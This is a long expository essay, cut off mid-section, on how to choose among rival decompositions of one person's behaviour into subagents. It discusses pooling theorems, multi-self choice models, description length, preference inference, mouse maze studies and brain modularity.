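# Criteria for choosing one decomposition of a person into subagents

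## How one person's behaviour fits many sets of subagents

People have long explained behaviour by dividing a person into parts. Plato split the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and economists now write models in which one person contains several selves with conflicting preferences. The approach suits conduct that does not look like the pursuit of a single aim, such as making a resolution in the morning and breaking it by evening. But quite different sets of parts, wanting quite different things, can produce exactly the same behaviour, so anyone who wants to speak of *the* parts of a person needs some further ground for choosing among them. The choice matters in psychotherapy, welfare economics and attempts to build machines that learn what someone values, because each requires deciding which of a person's conflicting wants to act on.

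A *subagent* is a part of a person described as having its own preferences and some influence on what the person does. Predicting behaviour from a list of subagents also requires an *aggregation rule*, which specifies how their preferences combine to produce it. A *decomposition* consists of the subagents and their aggregation rule. A *criterion* is a rule for preferring one decomposition to others that fit the same behaviour.

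Which subagents fit a person's behaviour depends heavily on the aggregation rule, which is easy to overlook. Parts might take turns, vote, or hold vetoes. In *Reason-based choice*, De Clippel and Eliaz have them bargain. On their view, a shopper who tends to pick the middle option on a shelf has reached a settlement between selves who rank the options by different standards. The rule can even determine whether it is worth speaking of parts at all. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* revises an earlier model in which traders each had clear preferences but the group's preferences had gaps. According to the essay, those gaps close once the traders can sign contracts with one another, and the group then behaves like a single agent.

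### One kitchen, two decompositions

Suppose a woman wants to lose weight but often eats late at night. At eleven in the evening she can eat fruit, cake or nothing. Over many evenings, she eats fruit 50% of the time, cake 30% and nothing 20%, so her behaviour is the probability distribution P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

One exact way to build such a distribution out of parts comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Their theory is meant for neural networks, but they take people as the standard example of an agent with several drives, and nothing in the mathematics depends on what the agent is made of. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and read its preferences off the probabilities: the more it favours an outcome, the more probability it puts there. A subagent with 0.8 on fruit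 would, left to itself, eat fruit four evenings in five. The subagents combine by *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome o, one raises every subagent's probability to the power of that subagent's weight and multiplies the results:

P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ ÷ Z

The weights w₁ to wₙ are non-negative and sum to one, and Z is the number that makes the combined probabilities sum to one. If a subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, the rule takes the weighted average of the subagents' utilities and converts it back into probabilities. With two equally weighted subagents, the combined probability of an outcome is the square root of the product of their two probabilities, divided by Z.

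Here are two pairs of equally weighted subagents for the woman in the kitchen. The names are only labels for the numbers.

| Decomposition | Subagent | Fruit | Cake | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter and craver | Dieter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Craver | 0.194 | 0.558 | 0.248 |
| Abstainer and snacker | Abstainer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| | Snacker | 0.708 | 0.255 | 0.038 |
| Either pair, pooled | The woman | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

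For the dieter and the craver, the square roots of the products are about 0.394, 0.236 and 0.158. They sum to 0.788, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The abstainer and the snacker give the same three numbers.

If she consists of a dieter and a craver, they disagree about *what* to eat, and the craver wants cake more than anything else. If she consists of an abstainer and a snacker, they disagree about *whether* to eat, and neither wants cake most. The abstainer alone would choose cake on 20 per cent of evenings and the snacker on about 25, but together they choose it on 30, because the abstainer makes fruit less likely, the snacker almost rules out eating nothing, and neither objects much to cake. A friend who believed in the craver might think that hiding the cake frustrates a real want of hers, while one who believed in the other pair would think it frustrates little.

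This ambiguity depends only partly on using an exotic aggregation rule. The obvious alternative is *linear pooling*, a weighted average of the probabilities, which Lee and colleagues compare to picking one part at random each evening and letting it dictate. Linear pooling does exclude some parts. The abstainer, for example, cannot hold half the weight, since half of its 0.6 for nothing is 0.3 and she goes without on only 0.2 of evenings. But averaging the dieter with a cake-lover, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), gives P, and so does averaging (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), neither of which puts cake first. We therefore still can't tell from P whether some part of her wants cake most.

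### Why there is always another set

The two pairs come from a method that always works. With equal weights, one subagent can have any distribution P₂ that gives every outcome some probability. The other subagent's probabilities are then set proportional to P(o)² ÷ P₂(o). When the two are multiplied, P₂ cancels and leaves P(o)², whose square root is P(o).

Lee and colleagues generalise this in two theorems. Theorem 11 covers any distribution P that gives every outcome some probability, any number n of subagents from two upwards, and any weights fixed in advance with at least two above zero. In every such case, there are n subagents, all different from one another and from P, that pool to P. The proof uses the same recipe with more subagents. Lee and colleagues choose n − 1 subagents freely, choose the last to cancel their joint effect, and slightly adjust the free choices if any two subagents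 coincide. Each subagent is a distribution of the same kind, so it can be split in the same way, and they also prove that replacing a subagent with parts that pool to it leaves the overall behaviour unchanged. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't limit how many subagents they have or how far those subagents can be divided.

Theorem 12 is the more troubling of the two for anyone already convinced that a person has a particular part. It starts with m given subagents, each of which gives every outcome some probability. For any total of at least m + 2 subagents, one can choose the others so that the pool equals P, as long as at least one given subagent has positive weight and so does the added subagent that cancels the effect of the rest. For example, a therapist might be sure that the woman has a saboteur with preferences (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), which strongly favour cake. We can arbitrarily add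 a part that wants to go to bed hungry, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). If each part has a third of the weight, a third part at (0.980, 0.012, 0.008), which almost always prefers fruit, brings the pool back to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). No record of her evenings could therefore be evidence against the saboteur. Her behaviour can rule out a part with positive weight only if that part gives zero probability to something she does. She eats cake, so she can't have such a part that gives cake zero probability, because it would veto cake for the whole person.

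Requiring every subagent to gain from the arrangement would rule out some groups. Lee and colleagues study this condition, and count a subagent as gaining if the average logarithm of its own probabilities is higher when outcomes follow P than when they follow its own distribution. Both pairs in the table fail because all four subagents lose. No two distinct subagents can both gain when there are only two possible outcomes, but some groups can pass when there are three or more. The condition could never single out one group, however, because the gain changes continuously with a subagent's distribution. If one group passes, slightly changing one member and offsetting that with a change in another gives a different group that also passes.

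Lee and colleagues prove only that such components exist in the probability model. The components need not be interpretable by a human or correspond to any identifiable circuit, and the paper asks readers to treat words like "persona" as heuristic names for them. "Dieter" and "craver" should be read the same way. The product of two distributions can match a woman's eating habits even if her brain contains nothing resembling a dieter or a craver.

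### Watching more choices

Watching her choose from other menus too would not distinguish the two pairs, on the simplest assumption that each part keeps the same relative liking for the options that remain. If the cake runs out, for example, the dieter and craver model predicts that she will choose fruit on five evenings in seven, and so does the abstainer and snacker model.

Economists have studied the same problem using definite choices instead of probabilities. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how many rankings are needed to explain a person's choices from every possible menu, if each choice only has to be the best available option on at least one ranking. In effect, one subagent governs each menu. With N options, N − 1 rankings always suffice, however erratic the person is. The proof starts with an option b that she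 does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, there is a ranking with that option first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains her choice. When she chooses b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some option x, and b is the best available option on the ranking headed by x.

The recipe leaves the choice of b partly open, which alone can produce conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose the woman takes fruit when all three options are available and when the choice is fruit or nothing. Offered cake or nothing, she takes nothing. But at a friend's house, where there is fruit and cake and it would be rude to refuse both, she takes cake. No single ranking fits, because she picks fruit over cake on the long menu and cake over fruit on the short one. If b is cake, the rankings fruit-cake-nothing and nothing-cake-fruit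 together fit her choices. If b is "nothing", the rankings fruit-nothing-cake and cake-nothing-fruit do too. Both explanations use two rankings, the fewest possible, and again they differ on whether some part of her puts cake first.

Kalai and colleagues suggest preferring the explanation with the fewest rankings, though they concede that this is crude. The count can mislead in either direction. A dieter who takes the healthiest option if it is healthy enough, and otherwise gives up and takes the tastiest, seems to have two motives, but a single ranking explains every choice. A voter who always picks the middle candidate needs nearly as many rankings as there are candidates, although the intuitive explanation is that two opposed considerations balance each other every time.

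Settling the aggregation rule in advance also does little to narrow the possible sets of subagents. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even a fully specified theory of how the selves' preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is also limited. This matters for the criteria because that limit has to come from something other than the person's choices.

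The difficulty remains if the person is modelled as a single agent. A common single-agent account of late-night eating is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives so much weight to rewards that are close at hand that they abandon plans made earlier in the day. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such an agent does not, in general, reveal enough about its preferences to work out what it would do if it pursued them optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows more broadly that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable procedure for turning goals into actions.

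### Describing behaviour and deciding whose wants count

Much of the disagreement about decompositions comes from using them for two purposes at once. The descriptive purpose is to explain how behaviour arises, so that one can predict what the woman will do when her kitchen, bedtime or medication changes. The normative purpose is to determine which subagents' wants count when somebody else has to act for her, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a husband who has been asked to lock the larder.

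*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) treats preferences and utilities, in the ordinary economic sense, as tools for organising what we know about behaviour and predicting choices we have not seen. They have no direct role in judging welfare, so predicting a person's choices well does not settle what is good for that person. The same reasoning applies to subagents. A set of preferences inferred from choices only restates those choices, so if they conflict, it cannot resolve the conflict, even if it appears to.

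Bernheim and Rangel illustrate the point with a reversal over time much like the woman's. At noon she would choose to eat nothing that night, but at eleven that night she chooses cake. Some people would go by the noon choice, because she makes it at a distance, before the processes that undermine self-control have started. Others would go by the later choice, because she appreciates the pleasure properly only in the moment and over-intellectualises it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel hold that patterns of choice cannot settle which view is right. Calling the noon chooser a planner and the late-night one an impulse does not settle it either, because doing so takes a side without changing the pattern of choices.

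Bernheim and Rangel's own remedy does without parts. They keep both choices and count option A as better than option B only if she never chooses B when A is available, which leaves having cake and having nothing unranked. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, instead explain choice as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. Because many sets of preferences explain the same choices, they characterise all of them and use the whole collection to put bounds on how much better or worse off a change leaves the person. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this method does not in general agree with standard welfare analysis even for someone whose choices are perfectly consistent, since consistent choices can also be explained as a compromise among conflicting preferences.

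A division into subagents can also help us decide how to treat someone even if it doesn't describe her brain accurately. Suppose the woman says that the part of her that wants cake at night is a visitor and the part that wants to be thinner is herself. Her division may be worthless as neuroscience, but it may still be a good reason to lock the larder if she asks.

### What a criterion has to do

A criterion is useful only if it narrows the set of possible decompositions. Theorems 11 and 12 leave an unlimited number of candidates, so a criterion that rules out many may still leave too many to act on, particularly if the remaining ones differ on something that matters, such as whether any part of the person wants cake most. The criterion must also rely on evidence that someone could get. It must suit its purpose as well, since finding the best decomposition for prediction does not establish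 whose wants count. A criterion that fails for one purpose may still suit the other, and choosing a single decomposition may not be necessary.

Five criteria have serious defenders. The shortest-description criterion favours the decomposition that takes the fewest bits to state, counting both the model and the behaviour it leaves unexplained. The separate-mechanism criterion favours subagents that match distinct parts of the brain, where each part's components interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. Under stability under intervention, a good decomposition still predicts correctly when someone changes one part from outside. For example, the share of evenings with cake should rise to about 56 per cent if the dieter stopped acting, but fall to about 25 per cent if the abstainer did. The evolutionary-function criterion favours subagents that correspond to what natural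 selection favoured, such as a drive to eat energy-rich food when it is available. Under reflective endorsement, the best description of the woman's parts, or the wants among them, is the one she accepts after thinking it over.

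## Shortest description and best prediction

The shortest-description criterion chooses the decomposition that minimises *description length*, L(model) + L(data given model), where the second term is the number of bits needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. Adding subagents makes the first term larger and usually makes the second smaller, because the model fits better. The criterion needs only a record of behaviour. If including subagents that nobody can observe makes the total description of that record much shorter, the criterion gives a reason to believe in them.

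### Patterns that save bits

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the best philosophical case for this approach. Dennett wanted to know whether beliefs and desires are real or just a convenient way of talking, and he began with a simpler case, pictures of 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white with random noise added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, sending the rule "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In his noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that using the rule saves nothing. He doubts that any pattern is left there, although the same program produced all the pictures.

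His description already has the two terms of the criterion. The blocks are the model, and the exceptions are the data given the model.

Dennett's example for wants is a chess-playing computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Such a computer is possible in principle, though it might take ten trillion cells. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would mean calculating the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised it was trying to win at chess could just look for a good move. This saves an enormous amount of work, and Dennett thinks we have the same kind of reason to attribute beliefs and desires to each other. If treating a woman as two subagents, a dieter and a craver, saved as much work, we would have an equally good reason to believe in both of them.

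A model that predicts behaviour well also allows a short description of it. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record an event to which the model assigned probability p, so the record is short when the model assigned high probabilities to what happened. This is why many researchers test a model on behaviour they left out when fitting it. A model with needless parts tends to do worse on such behaviour because it has fitted chance patterns in the original data.

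Dennett's test is easy to pass, though, and he admits that rival patterns can both pass it. He imagines Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can dismiss his error as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Both interpretations might be compact and reliable in the long run, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then make one of them right. The shortest-description criterion is stricter because it requires the smallest total, not just some saving, but two descriptions can still tie.

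### A hundred evenings

Suppose the woman who eats late at night keeps a diary for 100 evenings, 50 after workdays and 50 after free days. She eats cake on 40 of the workday evenings and 10 of the free-day evenings. A plain list of yes or no for each evening takes 100 bits.

The simplest model uses a single rate, under which she eats cake half the time. An event with probability one half takes one bit to record, so the evenings still take 100 bits, and we also have to state the rate. An estimate from n evenings is accurate only to about 1/√n, and stating it more finely would waste bits, so the rate takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 3.3 here. The total of 103 bits is longer than the plain list, so by Dennett's test the one-rate model describes no pattern.

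A model with one rate for workdays and another for free days does much better. With a rate of 0.8, the average evening takes −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, to encode, and a rate of 0.2 gives the same figure. Splitting the evenings again, by odd and even dates, adds two more rates and saves no bits per evening if she behaves the same on both.

| Model | Bits for the rates | Bits for the evenings | Total |
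|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One rate | 3.3 | 100 | 103.3 |
| Two rates: workdays, free days | 5.6 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| Four rates: also odd and even dates | 9.3 | 72.2 | 81.5 |

The method therefore keeps the split that matters and rejects the other, without anyone having to decide in advance how many regimes there are. But it can't distinguish two selves from one self whose taste changes. We could say that a tired self takes over after work and a rested self governs free days, or that one self likes cake more when she is tired. Both descriptions need two rates and a rule for when each applies, so both take the same 78 bits, and compression alone gives us no reason to call either regime an agent.

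Subagents make the description longer if it covers only one kind of situation. The woman's probabilities for fruit, cake and nothing sum to one, so two numbers describe her. Her two subagents, the dieter and the craver, need two numbers each, and when pooled they give the same prediction. Subagents can shorten the description only if the same ones recur in many situations.

### Counting selves

Economists have used a rougher measure, the number of selves. Kalai and colleagues prefer the explanation with the fewest rankings. They prove that as the number of options N grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero. Almost every pattern therefore needs the maximum of N − 1, much as almost every picture of 900 dots needs all 900 bits. If two rankings explain someone's choices among twenty options, those choices are unusually orderly.

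But the count leaves out the information needed to specify when each ranking applies. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs are the sign of a good kitchen. Two rankings explain his choices, and they concede that this explanation is appealing partly because it is easy to say when he uses each one. A ranking of ten dishes takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, so two take 44. The rule "use the second ranking if frog's legs are available" takes about three more, to name the dish. Without a rule, we might need up to one extra bit for each of the 1,013 menus that offer at least two of the ten dishes, although the number of selves would still be two.

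Counting selves also gives the wrong result for a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining a second-best chooser among N options takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is seven for a hundred slices. One ranking and the word "second" describe the guest completely, so description length matches common sense here, unlike the number of selves.

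In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) study models in which all the selves contribute to every choice. They find that, under an extra assumption about how the selves' utilities combine, a model generally needs at most five selves for each "mistake", meaning a departure from consistent choice. Anyone willing to add a few more selves can therefore explain away any inconsistency.

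By the standard of description length, a new self is worth adding only if it shortens the record of the person's choices. With ten options, listing an odd choice as an exception takes about 13 bits, ten to identify the menu and three to say what the person took. A new self takes at least 22 bits, even if it is only a ranking, so it has to account for at least two odd choices before it shortens the record. Adding five new selves to explain one mistake would take at least 110 bits.

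### Goals inferred from mice and people

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a *reward function* from behaviour. A reward function is a table of how much an agent gains from each action in each situation. The usual versions assume one reward function throughout. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model in which an animal switches between several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends on where the animal is. Fitting the model alternates between two steps. The first estimates which mode the animal was in at each moment, given the current estimates of the reward functions. The second adjusts the reward functions and switching probabilities to make the animal's observed moves as likely as possible.

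Ke and colleagues applied the model to ten thirsty mice that roamed a dark maze of 127 nodes for seven hours. One end point gave water, at most once every 90 seconds. They cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested its predictions on the rest. They tried two, three, four and five modes, and three fitted best. In one mode the mice headed for the water, in another they headed for the entrance, and in the third they explored. The researchers had not given the program the location of the water or the entrance. Some of the detail is also convincing. In the exploring mode, a mouse already at the water port gains 1.0 by leaving and only 0.4 by staying, which makes sense when the port has just given water and cannot yet give more.

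The choice of three reward functions is less certain than it looks. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) studied the same recordings with a small neural network that sets how much weight each reward function gets at each step. The fit to held-out recordings kept improving as they added reward functions, up to six, the most they tried. The last column converts their scores into the typical probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual move.

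| Reward functions | Average log-likelihood per step | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.59 |

Sheng and colleagues nevertheless chose three reward functions because the maze has only two obvious goals, the improvement slows from four onwards, and three made comparison with Ke and colleagues easy. They add that too many reward functions break the recordings into segments that nobody can name. These reasons are sensible, but they have more to do with what people can understand than with fit or description length.

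A rough calculation suggests that minimising description length would have favoured more reward functions, with the shortest total at five. Each extra reward function has 508 entries, one for each of four actions at 127 nodes, and the network needs about 130 more numbers to use it. With 119,000 recorded steps, each number takes ½ log₂ 119,000 bits, so an extra reward function adds about 5,400 bits to the description. A fourth shortens the record by about 10,000 bits and a fifth by 7,100, but a sixth shortens it by only 4,200, which is less than it adds.

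The figure of five also deserves little weight, because the network's input includes the action that the model is supposed to predict. This may inflate the scores, especially when there are many reward functions to choose from, and someone decoding the record would not know the action in advance.

 

The studies also interpret the modes differently. Both of these treat the runs to the entrance as pursuit of a goal, home. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), a related analysis of mice in a maze, labels the mode that takes them back to the entrance "tired". *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* mixes several goal maps in proportions that change over time, instead of switching between modes. The mice's behavior, like the woman's, could come from a tired self or from tiredness, and a good fit does not show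 which.

Sheng and colleagues also analysed recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The fit again improved all the way to six reward functions, but they reported four, which they named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. These are stages of one job, and it would be odd to say that one part of the operator wants to grasp and another wants to carry. The method detects a change of goal whether it comes from an inner conflict or from carrying out a single plan.

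### Predicting people without parts

If only prediction mattered, it might be best to forget about subagents. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the choices of 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next response from a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far. On participants whose data were kept out of the training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science. It beat those models in all but one experiment.

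In the *two-step task*, people can learn by repeating choices that were rewarded or by planning ahead using their knowledge of how the task works. The task bears directly on inner parts because its standard model combines two learning systems, one for each strategy. On a version with an unfamiliar story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the two-system model 0.61. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the task by itself, some of its runs looked like pure repetition, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as with real people.

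Centaur thus reproduces behaviour that psychologists explain with two systems, although nobody built two systems into it. The network may have learned something equivalent, so this doesn't show that people lack them. But it does show that a model can predict behaviour successfully without providing a list of the person's parts or wants. A version of Centaur trained on the woman's evenings might predict very well whether she will eat the cake, without helping her husband decide whether to lock the larder.

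On a simple count, Centaur is also the best predictor but far from the shortest description. Its advantage over the specialised models is about 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits, per choice, which would save about two million bits over all 10.7 million choices in the data. The parameters that the extra training added to Llama take up around 1.7 billion bits at the usual precision, before counting Llama itself, though a more efficient code could shrink that figure.

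### Why simplicity does not reveal what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the most serious objection to using simplicity to infer what a person wants. They describe a person as a *planner* and a reward function. The planner is the person's whole decision procedure, including every bias, and it turns any reward function into a *policy*, the full map from situations to actions. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume an observer knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing.

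Every reward function is compatible with π, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. The natural way to exclude such planners is to prefer simpler pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and show that three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair compatible with π can be.

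| Reward function | Planner | The woman on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces her policy whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants |

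The argument starts from the shortest compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, so π has a program only slightly longer than the pair's. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so each of them is at most a small constant c longer than the shortest pair.

How small c is depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible account of the woman is the single character "0" and every other account is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a *reasonable* language, one in which the conversions just described never add more than c bits. They cannot say exactly which languages qualify, but the conversions are operations such as searching for a maximum or putting a minus sign in front, which ordinary languages do in a line or two. Anyone designing a language to favour the sensible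 account would already need to know which account that was.

A fourth pair is more worrying because it is not obviously silly. It uses the sensible reward function with the sign of every reward reversed, and the sensible planner with an added first step that reverses the signs back. This pair produces the same policy and its description is almost exactly as long, so simplicity gives practically no reason to prefer one pair to the other. If the sensible account is that the woman wants to be healthy and often slips, the reversed account is that she wants to be ill and often slips in the other direction.

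Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this, given a reasonable language. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to explain how strong each bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

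That last argument is fairly weak, as they acknowledge, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the further claim were false, the sensible pair would be about as short as the absurd ones, and we still couldn't use simplicity to pick it out.

Some obvious repairs fail. Penalizing computing time as well as length does not exclude the first absurd pair, because its planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but it admits hybrids, such as one in which a woman wants nothing in half of her situations and wants whatever she does in the rest. Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake.

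### From one reward function to several subagents

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss subagents, so applying their result here is an inference, but it seems safe if the aggregation rule can vary. The subagents' preferences then take the place of the reward function, and the aggregation rule takes the place of the planner. A rule that outputs the woman's policy regardless of the subagents' preferences is compatible with any subagents, including two who want nothing. A dieter and a craver can be replaced by a diet-hater and a cake-hater if the rule reverses every subagent's preferences. Any decomposition, including the shortest, can be converted into these alternatives with a short added description, so their descriptions are not much longer than the shortest one.

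Fixing the rule helps with some of this. Logarithmic pooling, for example, does not allow negative weights, so a subagent's preferences cannot count in reverse. But choosing a rule in which each part pushes towards what it wants already assumes something about how wants and behaviour are related. Fixing the rule also does not stop the division from collapsing, because the shortest set of subagents that pools to the woman's behaviour is one subagent identical to her. If we insist on two, the shortest set is two copies of her.

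### Are divisions into parts cheap and useful?

A defender of the criterion can reply that real descriptions don't look like this. Goals are useful because they are compact. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that a reward function is usually much shorter than the policy it leads to. For example, "wants checkmate" is far shorter than a list giving a move for every position. Several goals that recur in different combinations should shorten the description even more.

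Some evidence supports the reply. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering around an empty arena, with behaviour coded as sequences of nine actions such as walking, sniffing and grooming. They compared their reward-based model with two others that also switch between modes but learn only what the mouse tends to do in each. All four versions of the reward-based model predicted held-out behaviour better than the other two models did, so at least in this experiment, describing each mode by a goal captured something that describing the mouse's habits missed.

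Reusing the same subagents across situations can also make the description much shorter. Suppose we record how often the woman chooses each of ten foods in each of fifty situations. Listing the probabilities takes 450 numbers, nine for each situation. If two subagents explain all her choices, and only their relative weights change between situations, we need 68 numbers, nine for each subagent and one weight for each situation. A reduction that large would be good evidence that her choices vary along a single dimension.

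Choosing the shortest description or the best prediction would not tell us which two subagents a person has. Suppose that her probabilities for fruit, cake and nothing are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) on calm evenings and (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) on stressful ones. We could treat these as two parts, each in sole charge on its own evenings, in which case neither prefers cake. Or we could keep the first part and replace the second with (0.29, 0.53, 0.17), which prefers cake and has half the weight on stressful evenings. Both decompositions make the same predictions with the same number of parameters. However many situations we add along the same dimension, we can always move the two parts further apart and adjust the weights. This barely changes the bit count, but it can change whether some part of her wants cake most.

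In the chess example, the shortest program for the player's moves probably contains a search for checkmate, and so a sensible goal. But the absurd pair that rewards the player for whatever it does contains the same program, which it uses to work out which moves to reward. The sensible and absurd descriptions are therefore nearly the same length and differ only in which part of the program we label as the goal. To prefer one label, we would have to look at how the program is structured, and for a person we would also need evidence that the brain is structured the same way.

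## Separate mechanisms in the brain

Two decompositions can predict the same choices and still imply different things about a person's brain. When the woman chooses between cake and fruit, the dieter pushes strongly towards fruit and the craver towards cake. In the other decomposition, the abstainer has no preference and the snacker prefers fruit, though less strongly than the dieter does. If neuroscientists found one circuit in her brain that pushed hard against cake and another that pushed for it, they would have evidence for the dieter and the craver that no diary could provide. If they instead found one circuit that held back eating of any kind and another that mildly favoured fruit, they would have evidence for the abstainer and the snacker.

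Under the separate-mechanism criterion, the best decomposition is therefore the one whose subagents match the brain's actual parts. Similarly, a petrol car and a hybrid can make the same journey at the same speed, so we open the bonnet to find out which has two motors. No record of the woman's evenings can rule out the saboteur, but this criterion could, if nothing in her brain corresponds to one.

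### What counts as a part

Herbert Simon gave the standard account of parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its components interact strongly within each part and weakly, but not negligibly, between parts. His example was heat spreading through a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room.

In an example with invented numbers, two rooms have two cubicles each. Each degree of difference between two cubicles changes the temperature of both by 10 degrees an hour if they share a room, but by only 0.1 if they don't. A temperature difference within a room then halves about every two minutes, while a difference between the rooms' averages takes about an hour and three-quarters to halve. The rooms hardly affect each other over a few minutes, and over a day they affect each other only through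 their averages. If the dieter were a part in Simon's sense, its workings would hardly depend on the craver from one second to the next. Over an evening, it would respond only to some summary of the craver, such as how strong the craving was.

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and Evaluating Community Structure in Networks*, proposed a way to score a division into parts. It takes the share of all coupling that falls inside the parts and subtracts the share we would expect if the components had the same total coupling but were linked at random:

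Q = Σ [ C_in / C − (S / 2C)² ]

The sum runs over the parts. C is the total coupling between all pairs of components, C_in is the coupling between pairs inside the part, and S adds up the couplings that each component in the part has with every other component, inside or outside the part. Dividing the building into its two rooms scores 0.48. Pairing each cubicle with one from the other room scores −0.49, treating all four cubicles as separate parts scores −0.25, and leaving the building undivided scores 0. Choosing the division with the highest score therefore determines the number of parts as well as their boundaries.

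The best division is obvious with four cubicles, but Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2010) found that large networks often have a great many divisions that score nearly as high as the best one, and that some of these are very different from each other. Applying the score to a brain also requires choosing what to count as coupling. It could be nerve fibres, correlated activity or the effect of one region on another, and these may give different results.

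Philosophers often mean something more specific by a module. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor described modules as fast, automatic and, above all, *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that they cannot use most of what the person knows. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system cannot use the measurement. Fodor thought perception and language work like this but reasoning and deciding do not, since almost anything we know can bear on what we decide. If he was right, the dieter cannot be a module in his sense, because it draws on everything the woman has read about food.

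Peter Carruthers argues in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) that the mind consists largely of modules, including systems that produce desires, but his criteria for a module are much weaker. A module must have its own function and be at least partly separable from other systems. It need only use a small part of the person's information at a time, though no particular piece of information has to be inaccessible to it. A hunger system and a system concerned with social standing could both qualify, and they could produce different desires at dinner. This definition makes subagents easier to find in the brain but leaves their boundaries more open to dispute.

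### One valuation system or two?

The best-known attempt to find conflicting selves in the brain concerns impatience. Someone might prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but prefer $11 in a year and a day to $10 in a year. Economists describe this with a formula in which a reward of value u is worth u now and βδᵗu after a delay of t, where β is a fixed penalty on any delayed reward and δ is an ordinary discount factor. If β is 0.7 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, $11 tomorrow is worth $7.70, which is less than $10 today. When both rewards are at least a year away, the penalty applies to both, so the $11 is worth $7.70 and the $10 is worth only $7.

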